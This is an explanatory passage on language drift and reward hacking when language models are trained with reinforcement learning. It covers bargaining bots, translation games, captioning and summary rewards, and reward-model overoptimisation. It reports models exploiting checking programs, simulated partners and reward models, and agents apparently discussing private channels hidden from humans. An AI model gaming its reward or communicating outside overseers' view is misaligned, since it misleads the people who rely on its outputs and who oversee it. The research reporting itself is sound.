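It is harder to settle whether the strange messages meant anything. Batra suggested that bots can invent codes, such as repeating a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates one of Bob's messages, "i i can i i i everything else", as an offer to take three items and leave the rest, and calls the shorthand efficient. Something like this is possible, because the number of times Bob writes "i" varies between one and five. Alice's repetitions look more like degenerate text. Alice always writes "to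 me" eight times after "zero" and seven times after "a ball", so the count adds no information beyond the words before it.

A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. But a deal doesn't prove that the messages carried information. Two bots that trained together could have settled on a default split, such as Bob always taking the hats, and entered it regardless of what they wrote. Researchers could check by swapping in messages from a different game and seeing whether the bots made fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues report no such test, so the claim that the bots had found a more efficient language remains a guess.

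### Codes that researchers could read

Batra also worked on a simpler game whose messages the researchers could decode. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed one bot an object with one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles, giving 64 possible objects. A second bot had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, it sent one symbol as a question and received one symbol as an answer. The symbols had no meaning at the start, so the bots had no English to drift from. The experiment therefore shows what kind of language a task reward produces by itself.

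When each bot had 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both stood for a filled red triangle. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each possible value. The bots could have used these symbols as a human-like code, but they still gave the same answer symbol different meanings depending on the question and the round.

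Stable meanings appeared only after the researchers limited the answering bot to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Without that memory, the bot could not tell the first round from the second, so it could not give a symbol a different meaning in each. The symbol X then always stood for a question about colour, and the answer 1 to that question always meant blue.

All three versions reached 100% accuracy on the objects used in training. On new objects, the bots identified both attributes 25.6% of the time with the large vocabulary, 38.5% with the smaller one and 74.4% with the restricted memory. The orderly code worked much better on new objects, but the training reward could not favour it because the other codes already earned the maximum.

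Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar shortcut in pilot experiments with the same 64 objects. Given enough symbols, the answering bot described the entire object with a single symbol. For a harder game with real photographs, they first trained the bots on human conversations about pictures so that the bots would not have to reinvent English. The questioning bot read a one-sentence caption and asked about a photograph that only the answering bot could see. After each answer, the questioning bot predicted a numerical description of the photograph, and both bots received a reward equal to the reduction in its error. The reward did not score the conversation itself, unlike the hand-built rewards for qualities such as coherence in some earlier dialogue systems.

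The reward-trained pair did significantly better than bots trained only on human conversations. The questioning bot stopped copying the questions people ask and moved towards ones its partner was good at answering. This shift would raise the bot's perplexity on human questions even if its own questions were still in perfect English.

### Rewarding words or rewarding decisions

Two years later, Zhao and colleagues repeated the bargaining experiment with a different network. They again kept the partner frozen and made one supervised update for every four reinforcement learning updates. Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, which means a typical eight-word human message became almost 40 times less probable under the model. The networks and training settings differed between the two experiments, so it is hard to say why the same safeguards worked less well.

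Yet this bot also still wrote English. In one sample game it writes "I need the hat and ball" three times, until its partner gives in. Zhao and colleagues found that it had learned to exploit the simulated partner, which would eventually accept if the bot kept insisting. In 200 test scenarios it used only five different messages, down from 109 before the training. Much of the rise in perplexity may therefore come from the human sentences that the bot no longer uses, not from bad grammar in the few that remain.

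The damage was much greater on MultiWoz, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which a system helps a user with requests such as finding a train. Zhao and colleagues had the model write every system turn in an existing conversation while the user's turns stayed as recorded, so no partner could misunderstand a badly worded response. A program then checked whether the responses had provided all the information the user asked for. The most successful of the models rewarded word by word received no supervised updates. Its success rate rose from 61.0% to 79.1%, close to the 82.3% of the human responses, but its perplexity more than quadrupled and its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4.

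The model had learned to exploit the checking program by listing as many details as possible. One response starts as a sentence about a train's departure and ends in placeholders for days and train numbers. When the researchers made one supervised update for every hundred reinforcement learning updates, the response to the same request was a readable offer to book a ticket. Even this small amount of supervised training improved perplexity and BLEU, but it limited the final reward.

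To compare methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues proposed a curve that shows the best reward a method can reach within a given perplexity limit. They recorded the perplexity pᵢ and the average reward Rᵢ at each checkpoint i during training. For a limit x, the height of the curve is

y = max Rᵢ over all checkpoints with pᵢ < x.

With a perplexity limit of 7, for example, the curve excludes the final bargaining bot, whose perplexity is 8.23, and shows the best reward from an earlier checkpoint. On both datasets, these models could raise their reward only by moving away from human language.

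Zhao and colleagues' own method lets the reward change what a bot decides to say but not how it puts that into words. An encoder reads the conversation so far, c, and chooses a code z. A decoder then turns the code into a response x, so that

p(x | c) = p(x | z) × p(z | c).

In the most successful versions, the code consists of ten numbers with twenty possible values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. Nobody assigns meanings to the codes. The encoder and decoder learn to use them together by imitating human conversations. Reinforcement learning then updates only the encoder, with the gradient

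∇J = E[Σ R_t ∇ log p(z_t | c_t)],

where t counts the bot's turns and R_t is the reward that follows turn t, minus a baseline. A whole response now counts as one decision, so the program no longer has to spread the credit over every word. The decoder stays as it was after imitation. If a code used to produce "I would like both hats", the reward can make the bot choose that code more often, but it can't turn the sentence into "hats two me".

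| Task and method | Perplexity before → after | Task score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, reward on words, with supervised updates | 5.23 → 8.23 | 3.75 → 7.61 points |
| Bargaining, reward on codes | 5.35 → 6.14 | 2.65 → 7.27 points |
| MultiWoz, reward on words, no supervised updates | 3.98 → 17.11 | 61.0% → 79.1% |
| MultiWoz, reward on codes | 4.05 → 5.22 | 57.4% → 79.2% |

The bots with codes scored about as well and stayed much closer to human text, without any supervised updates during the reward training. In bargaining, the number of different messages rose from 58 to 202, and the bot tried several tactics, such as asking what its partner preferred. The method needed a small penalty during the imitation stage to keep the codes varied. Without it, the bargaining bot's best reward was 4.23 instead of 7.27, because the bot tried too few alternatives for reinforcement learning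 to work with.

Even with the decoder fixed, the model's output still moved away from the human responses, and BLEU on MultiWoz fell from 19.1 to 12.8. Part of this drop may be harmless, because the reward-trained model gave users more information than before and BLEU penalises content that the human response lacks. The encoder may also have chosen combinations of codes that the decoder had rarely seen. These results come from simulated partners and a checking program, so they don't show how well either kind of bot would have worked with people.

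### Self-play with a large language model

All these systems were tiny by current standards and knew little English beyond their training conversations. Large language models now write fluently before any reward training begins. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to discuss private channels that humans could not read, and some journalists recalled the panic of 2017. But Kahn points out that these models were no longer learning from what they did, and that posts about secret channels resemble the science fiction and forum messages in their training data. Such posts are not language drift, because the agents were not being trained on a reward.

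*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) provides a better comparison, returning to the bargaining game with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the conversations that scored above average. The main experiments used neither of the safeguards from 2017, since both players changed after every round and the model saw no human bargaining.

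They also varied the reward. If one player's items are worth X to that player and the other's are worth Y to the other, the first player receives

R = X + λY.

With λ = 0 this is the original game. With λ = 1 the players share a score, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss.

The model's average score against its own copy rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in the original game and from 0.7 to 12.1 with a common score. Scores with human partners also rose, from 0.8 to 4.9 in the original game and from 4.6 to 11.6 with a common score. People could not have done so well with a partner that wrote in a private code. In the strictly competitive version, however, the models learned to reach agreements with their own copies but routinely failed to do so with people.

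Before training, only 6.8% of the model's games against itself ended in a valid deal, because it broke the rules, invented items or contradicted itself. After training, 96.4% did in the original game, and the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6%. The model was not bargaining more cleverly, but it had a lot to gain from using ordinary language correctly, so selection favoured natural language.

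In the original game, conversations grew shorter and the model used fewer different words. When the players had a common score, conversations grew longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded. Liao and colleagues suggest that players with a common score benefit from sharing all their information, including their private values. The reward thus affected how varied the language was, even though neither version of the game scored the wording.

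Liao and colleagues offer possible reasons why the language stayed natural. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to adapt to its own habits, or stronger models may be less prone to the problem. A large model has also learned from many writers, so playing against itself may be more like playing against a varied group. The model played 5,000 games in ten rounds of 500, more than the 4,086 that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017, so the number of games doesn't explain the difference in results. But the model changed only between rounds, so an odd phrase had at most ten chances to feed back into the next set of games. The training also only imitated successful conversations and never directly lowered the probability of failed ones. A long policy gradient run, which would update the model more often and penalise failures, would be a harder test.

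One result suggests that the language or the bargaining might soon have deteriorated. In a variant of the original game, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on games played by the stronger GPT-4, then trained it through self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the model's average score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while its score against a copy of itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6. A growing private code could explain this pattern, but so could tactics that work only on a familiar partner, as the bargaining bots had already shown in 2017.

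## How far can wording and meaning drift when every step is measured?

When GPT-3.5's scores with people fell in that last experiment, nobody could tell whether its language or its bargaining had changed, because many messages are reasonable at any point in a negotiation. In translation, researchers know what each message should say and can check whether it does.

### A translation game with an answer key

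Lee and colleagues joined two small translation models in a chain. The first turns a French sentence into an English message, and the second turns that message into German. The first model's reward is

R = log p(German reference | English message),

the log-probability that the second model gives to a human German translation after reading the message. The first model learns from this reward through REINFORCE. The second learns by imitating the German reference, whatever message it receives, so it can adapt to any change in the English.

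The sentences were captions for 30,000 photographs, with each caption in French, German and English. Training in the game did not use the English captions, so they could serve as references. BLEU between the message and the English caption measures drift, and BLEU between the final German translation and the German caption measures success. Both models had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks, so the messages began as English.

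The first model had no incentive to end its messages, and they became very long, with the same token repeated many times. Extra length lowers BLEU by itself, so Lee and colleagues cut off each message at the length of the French sentence, so that any fall in BLEU had to come from the words themselves. The cut-off also hid the extra length, which was itself a symptom of drift, so the results probably understate the drift that the reward alone would have caused.

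| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First model frozen, second model trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, plus image-matching reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both trained, plus language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both trained, plus both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, German BLEU rose by 8.2 points while English BLEU fell by 14.8, to less than half its starting value. But German BLEU also rose by 6.1 points when the first model was frozen so that its English could not change. About three quarters of the gain therefore required no drift and came from the second model getting used to captions and to the first model's way of translating them.

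Training the first model as well added only 2.1 points of German BLEU, and that gain did not depend on such bad English, since the versions with extra rewards kept more of their English and produced better German. This comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the extra rewards brought in knowledge from other data. Still, if the drifted English had been an especially good code for German, we would expect the German to get worse when the messages were pulled back towards English, but it improved.

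### What the English turned into

One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The model trained on the task reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The second model translated this into good German meaning "an older man in a black shirt is looking at the table". Perhaps "teaching" had come to mean "man", but the second model could also have filled in "man" based on the thousands of captions in its training data.

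The code did not always preserve the meaning. When the original described a football player in red and white talking to a coach, the message was a jumble that contained "football american" twice. The German then described a player talking to another player in a red shirt instead of a coach.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often a message contained the words in the human translation, using a separate set of translated talks. With the task reward alone, the first model produced "to" in 36% of the cases where the human translation had it, and full stops in 22%. They suggest that the German depends mostly on content words, so training did little to preserve the rest.

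A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) had one model summarise a passage for a second, frozen model, which had to answer a question about it. The reward was the overlap between that answer and the correct one. Before training, the researchers deleted all stop words, such as "the" and "of", from the original passages, and the second model's answers became only slightly worse. A reward that depends on such a reader therefore does little to preserve function words.

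When Stöpler and colleagues then trained the summariser with a penalty on length, it began to drop function words, as in a telegram. The effect was much weaker when they instead penalised text to which the second model gave a low probability. Leaving out "the" makes a sentence shorter but also less probable, so the second penalty gives the model less reason to drop it. The limit on message length in the translation game may have created a similar pressure, though that model had room to write "table" six times.

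The clearest change of meaning was the use of "punk" for "child". For a caption about a child sitting on a rock, one model wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and its partner's German output matched the reference exactly. The model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the models must have learned the new meaning during the game. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the German was right in those 15 cases. In the two they print, it correctly mentions a child, although in one the child is reading a book instead of eating a snack.

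### How two models can agree on the wrong meaning

Jacob and colleagues used their game with two shapes and two buttons to work out when such a swap happens. Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the message that is correct in English, and l the probability that the listener presses the button the message names. The players succeed if both follow English or if both get it the wrong way round, so their chance of success is

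J = s × l + (1 − s) × (1 − l).

Raising s increases J at a rate of 2l − 1, and raising l increases it at a rate of 2s − 1. If s starts at 0.2 and l at 0.6, training first pushes the speaker towards English at a rate of 0.2 and the listener away from it at 0.6. The listener soon falls below 0.5, after which the speaker also moves away from English. Jacob and colleagues prove that the pair ends up with swapped meanings whenever s + l starts below 1.

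The same formula shows why freezing a partner helps. If l stays at 0.6, the speaker's rate of change stays positive, so the speaker moves steadily towards English. But the formula doesn't fully explain "punk". Two models that have already learned to translate should both start above 0.5 for a word as common as "child", and the formula predicts that they will then keep the English meaning. Chance in the sampling may have started the swap, or the change from talks to captions may have made one of the models less reliable on the word.

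### Why fluent English can still mean the wrong thing

The first of Lee and colleagues' remedies was to reward messages that were probable English. They added a multiple of log p(message) to the reward, with the probability coming from a separate language model trained on Wikipedia articles. English BLEU recovered from 12.38 to 21.63, but most of the improvement was in grammar:

| Share of reference words that the messages contained | Task reward only | Plus language-model reward | Plus both extra rewards |
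|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The message about the old man became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. The jacket's colour was missing from both the message and the German. The quotation marks look like a small case of reward hacking. They are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions, so adding them was probably an easy way to make a message score as more probable.

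This reward can't prevent changes in meaning because log p(message) does not depend on the French sentence. "A child is sitting on a rock" and "a dog is sitting on a rock" are both good English. If the two sentences are equally probable and equally common in the data, the first model can swap "child" and "dog" everywhere, and neither part of the reward changes once the second model learns the swap. Lee and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the message for two elephants and a lion is "democracy is a political system".

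Their second remedy penalised such swaps. A separate model, trained on captioned photographs, scored how well each message matched the photograph that the French caption described. A picture of a child is a poor match for "dog", so calling the child a dog lowers the reward. Adding this score to the language-model reward raised English BLEU to 23.65 and brought back more nouns, verbs and adjectives. Lee and colleagues saw no swaps like "punk" in this version.

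The messages from the combined version were slightly less probable as English than those from the version with only the language-model reward, but closer to the human captions. Messages can therefore score better on fluency and still have drifted more. Without the language model, the image reward raised English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20, because it did little to reward the first model for writing grammatically.

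The choice of language model mattered too. With one trained on photo captions from the MS COCO dataset, English BLEU reached 25.05, and adding the image reward raised it to 26.24, close to the original 27.18. The image reward was possible only because every sentence described a photograph, and a negotiation or a mathematical proof usually has no picture to compare it with.

Meaning can drift even when the grammar is fixed. In a strategy game with many more possible actions than the two buttons, Jacob and colleagues had one model choose from 500 instructions written by people while another carried them out. Training both on wins raised their win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the second model sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Jacob and colleagues think this misreading spread because spearmen were slightly stronger, which helped win games.

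They also paired the trained second model with the original instruction-giver, which had only imitated people. The win rate was 48.4%, compared with 65.7% for the second model with its training partner and 30.3% for the original pair. The second model had therefore kept some of the ordinary meanings. Part of the gap between 48.4% and 65.7% may reflect the original instruction-giver's poorer strategy.

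### Describing one of two pictures

A translator has to convey the whole sentence, but many messages only need to convey enough for the reader to act. Lazaridou and colleagues studied such messages with their picture game, which used simple cartoon scenes, each with about six captions written by people. The speaker started as a captioning model, which described one picture without seeing the other.

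They measured three kinds of drift:

- For structural drift, they used the log-probability of the message under a general language model.
- For semantic drift, they used its log-probability under a model that also sees the target picture, along with the number of words it shares with human captions.
- For pragmatic drift, they compared the success of the listener that trained with the speaker to the success of human listeners.

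The first two measures overlap, because a badly formed sentence is improbable whether or not the model is given the picture. The speaker that produced the description made up mostly of the word "camping" scored very poorly on both. The third measure requires human participants and is still only a proxy, since people can also fail because a description is vague.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared two main ways of using the reward. Reward fine-tuning changes the captioning model itself. Reranking leaves that model frozen, samples 20 captions from it, and trains a separate scorer to choose one. In the most successful version, the score of a caption c is proportional to

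p(target | c, both pictures) × p(c | target picture).

The first factor is the scorer's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target picture after reading c. The second is the probability the captioning model assigns to c. If both pictures show Mike in a hat but only the target shows a bear, the first factor is about 0.5 for "Mike has a hat" and close to 1 for a caption about the bear.

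| Speaker, tested on similar pictures | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people | Log-probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward only, no English to start with | 98% | 50% | not measured |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reranking, best version | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

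The speaker that began with no English did best with its own listener, but people who read its messages did no better than chance. Reward fine-tuning made the captioning model more successful with its listener but less successful with people. A KL penalty restored most of the fluency but not all of the success with people. Of these methods, only reranking improved on the captioning model for human listeners.

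This comparison favours reranking, because the scorer saw both pictures while the fine-tuned speaker saw only the target. The speaker could learn which kinds of detail tend to be useful, but couldn't tailor its description to a particular pair. However, this disadvantage doesn't explain why fine-tuning made the descriptions worse for people, since the original captioning model didn't see the second picture either.

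Reranking did not entirely prevent drift. A different version of the scorer sometimes chose captions that used "tree" for the ground. Every caption came from the frozen model, so the scorer must have caused the shift by choosing captions that were wrong for the picture. Reranking also can't produce a description that the captioning model would never sample. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have little to do with the situation.

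### Agreements that people cannot see

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift could occur on its own by replacing the captioning model with captions people wrote for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. They trained a scorer to choose among these captions and gradually let training change more of the two agents.

| What the reward could change | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
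|---|---|---|
| The scorer | 88% | 92% |
| The scorer and the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| The scorer and both agents' vision networks | 96% | 88% |

When the agents had more freedom to adapt to each other, they did better together, but people did slightly worse. The caption "Mike has a hat" came from this experiment. When several captions are true, the choice of one can itself be a signal. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence might have come to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target picture had darker pixels. People's scores fell by only four percentage points, but checking the captions for grammar or truth could not have revealed the problem, because people had written every one of them.

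They then tried a listener trained on human captions and kept frozen. With this listener, the fine-tuned speaker with a KL penalty succeeded with people 75% of the time, up from 69%, but still did worse than the captioning model with no reward training. One reranker reached 93% with the frozen listener and 86% with people. A speaker can still learn the peculiarities of a frozen listener, as the bargaining bots did.

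### From small recurrent networks to large models

The translators and picture-describers were tiny recurrent networks. Lee and colleagues' translators each had a single layer of 256 units in the encoder and another in the decoder. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) repeated the translation game with six-layer Transformers. With the first model frozen, the system scored 36.3 for English and 30.8 for German. Training both models on the task reward raised the German score to 33.2 but lowered the English score to 29.6.

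The drop of 6.7 points is less than half the drop in the original experiment, but Noukhovitch and colleagues also changed the training settings, so the newer architecture may not explain the difference. English BLEU rose early in training, probably because the models were adapting to captions, and fell only later. Someone who stopped training early could therefore have concluded that the reward improved the English. Researchers have since used the game to test remedies such as seeded iterated learning, in which Lu and colleagues periodically train a fresh copy of the model to imitate the drifted one.

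In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, to describe an object in a photograph so that a frozen listener could point to it. They used a KL penalty throughout their main experiments. When the reward depended only on whether the listener found the object, success with human listeners rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, and the descriptions remained readable. The opposite happened to Lazaridou and colleagues' fine-tuned speaker. The difference could come from the larger model, the frozen listener, or this speaker's ability to see everything the listener saw.

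Other rewards made the same model's output stranger. One scored each word by how much closer it brought the listener's guess to the object. The speaker trained on it put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions and sometimes put spaces inside words. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. Another speaker occasionally wrote only coordinates, which the listener could follow because of its own earlier training. When the reward favoured brief descriptions, removing the KL penalty shrank them to one or two tokens, even though the reward on validation examples rose.

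The results of these experiments are less certain to apply to reasoning models. A chain of thought doesn't come with a human reference for every sentence, so researchers can't measure its drift with BLEU in the same way. There is also no separate reader to freeze, because the same model writes the text and uses it to reach the answer, and training changes both abilities at once. In this respect, a reasoning model is more like two agents that learn together than a speaker with a frozen listener.

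Sullivan and Koller treat the older picture games as evidence about tasks that reward communication, and look for the same effect in small Transformers trained to solve arithmetic problems. In two of the three models they tested, separately trained copies followed one another's reasoning less well after reward training than after supervised fine-tuning. We would expect this if each copy had developed its own equivalents of "punk".

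## Why is it so hard to write a reward that covers everything good text needs?

The dialogue and translation games rewarded a result and put no constraint on the wording. An alternative is to score the text itself, using an automatic metric, a model that compares text with a picture, or a model of human preferences. Researchers have tried all three since the mid-2010s. In many of the experiments, the score rose while the text got worse, because the score omitted or mismeasured something that readers care about.

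### One number for many qualities

A good summary is grammatical, true, relevant and coherent, with a suitable length and tone. A reward turns all of these qualities into one number. Suppose we reward our bargaining bot for politeness alone, and a program gives 0.80 to "I would like both hats and one ball, please" and 0.81 to "please hats please ball please thanks". Because the reward doesn't measure grammar, training makes the second message more probable at the expense of the first, even though its politeness score is only slightly higher and its grammar is much worse.

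Adding a grammar score to the reward protects grammar only if the score measures it well. We can think of any reward as the true quality of a text plus an error. Training for high rewards will find good texts, but it will also find bad texts with large positive errors. A scorer that is right about 999 texts in 1,000 would still misjudge about 10³⁷ of the 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings that can be made from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

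Researchers usually check a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of existing texts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, point out that good text should score highly and that high-scoring text should also be good. The usual check only weakly tests whether high-scoring text is good, because the rated texts come from people or from systems trained to imitate people, and reward training then produces texts unlike any of them.

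A metric can stop being a useful measure of quality even while the text is still fluent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) tested ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. When two summaries of a Reddit post came from models trained only to imitate, human raters preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a stronger model trained on human preferences, that figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

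### Rewards for word overlap

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles, first by imitating human-written summaries. They then trained one version using only ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the human-written one, with gaps allowed. Another version combined this reward with continued imitation. Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written it.

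| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE scores and the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, even though overlap with a human summary should capture relevance better than style. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, begins with two sound sentences copied from the article. It later breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps" and ends in stray full stops and single words. It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article.

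A little arithmetic suggests why fragments pay. If a summary of g words shares m words with a reference of r words, its ROUGE-1 score is

F = 2m / (g + r),

or 100 times this on the scale in the table. Adding one more word raises the expected score if the chance of a match is greater than F/2. At a score of 0.4, that means any word with more than a one in five chance. A word such as "in" can easily pass this test without belonging to a sentence. ROUGE-L also takes account of word order, but an extra word at the end can still extend the matching series. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

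The summaries could have looked even worse if Paulus and colleagues had not prevented all their models from repeating any three-word sequence within a summary, which ruled out long loops like those in the translation game. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) later left the scores of the version trained only on ROUGE out of its comparison because that version's summaries were hard to read.

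Training can also raise the score without making the text noticeably better or worse. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training translation models on a reward similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences. For an English-to-French system that combined eight models, this training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. People rated 500 of the translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations averaged 4.82.

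The paper offers three possible explanations: the sample was too small, the gain in BLEU was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what people value. We can't tell from the ratings which is right, but Google was uncertain enough to leave reward training out of its tests on production data. The French did not become garbled, probably because the system kept imitating human translations during reward training. Some of the gain may also have been real, since the paper suggests that reward training taught the models to translate the whole sentence.

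Image captioning is a clearer case of a well-tested metric failing as a reward. Liu and colleagues trained captioning models on several metrics, including SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions. In earlier tests, SPICE had matched human ratings more closely than any other metric. But a model trained on it described a fire truck as "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street", and kept writing about buses and streets until it reached the 30-word limit.

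SPICE ignores fluency as long as it can parse the caption, so it did little to discourage the repeated phrases. It met the first of Liu and colleagues' requirements but not the second. The CIDEr metric compares short runs of words and gives more weight to distinctive ones. Models trained to maximise CIDEr write fluent captions, but they tend to leave out details that distinguish one picture from another. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) gives one example, "a group of people riding bikes down a city street".

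### A reward for matching the picture

To get more specific captions, that paper replaced overlap with human captions by a score from CLIP. This is a pair of networks trained on images and text from the web, one of which turns a picture into a vector and the other a caption. The reward is

R = 2.5 × max(cos(picture, caption), 0),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. CLIP learned to match captions with pictures and never had to write a sentence, so it had little reason to learn grammar.

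The researchers also tested whether a retrieval program could find the right picture from each caption.

| Training | CLIP score | CIDEr | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and grammar reward | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

With the CLIP reward, the program found the right picture almost twice as often as with imitation, and more often than with a human caption (29.5%). But the CIDEr score fell by about 90%, and one caption of a foggy airport ends "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

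The retrieval result exaggerates the gain, because the retrieval program was itself a version of CLIP and may share the reward's mistakes. But some of the extra detail was real. People listed the objects, backgrounds and relations in each picture, and the captions from the CLIP reward contained more of the listed words than the imitation model's captions did. This measure doesn't penalise extra words, so it can improve even when a caption rambles. Two years later, *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also found that rewards based on CLIP led to repeated words and captions without grammatical structure.

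### Rewards learned from human judgements

A reward model seems to avoid the need to list the qualities of good text, since people can recognise a good summary without defining one. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model r on people's choices between pairs of summaries. For a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected one y₂, training minimises

−log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

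This worked well on ordinary summaries. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the largest of these reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. A language model trained on its scores, with a KL penalty, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones, even after allowing for length.

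Stiennon and colleagues then trained models to optimise an earlier reward model's score more and more strongly. Human ratings improved at first and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. In one post, a person had left a password on a work computer, and their replacement was watching Netflix all day. The over-trained model's summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

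Most of the words are English and a reader can almost follow the summary, but it gets the facts wrong. Nobody in the post postponed anything or offered a compromise. The paper prints eight such summaries, of posts on topics including landlords, scars and gymnastics, and all eight contain "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row and the word "pls". The model had learned to use a few phrases that the reward model scored too highly, whatever the post was about.

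The most strongly trained model had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the divergence was at least 5.2 per token, which means a typical token was at least 180 times more probable under the trained model than under the original. The people who provided the comparisons had never judged summaries like these, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn that they were bad.

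Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall more precisely by replacing the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then trained a language model on a proxy's score, without a KL penalty, and followed its gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score is approximately

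R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and the starting model scores 0.

The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α. If α is 1, for example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves it from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106. With a better reward model, training can therefore go much further before the gain starts to shrink, but the formula still predicts that it will.

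Ordinary noise in the proxy would not produce this decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among texts with proxy score s, the average true quality is then

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real, and quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to score them higher, and it continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

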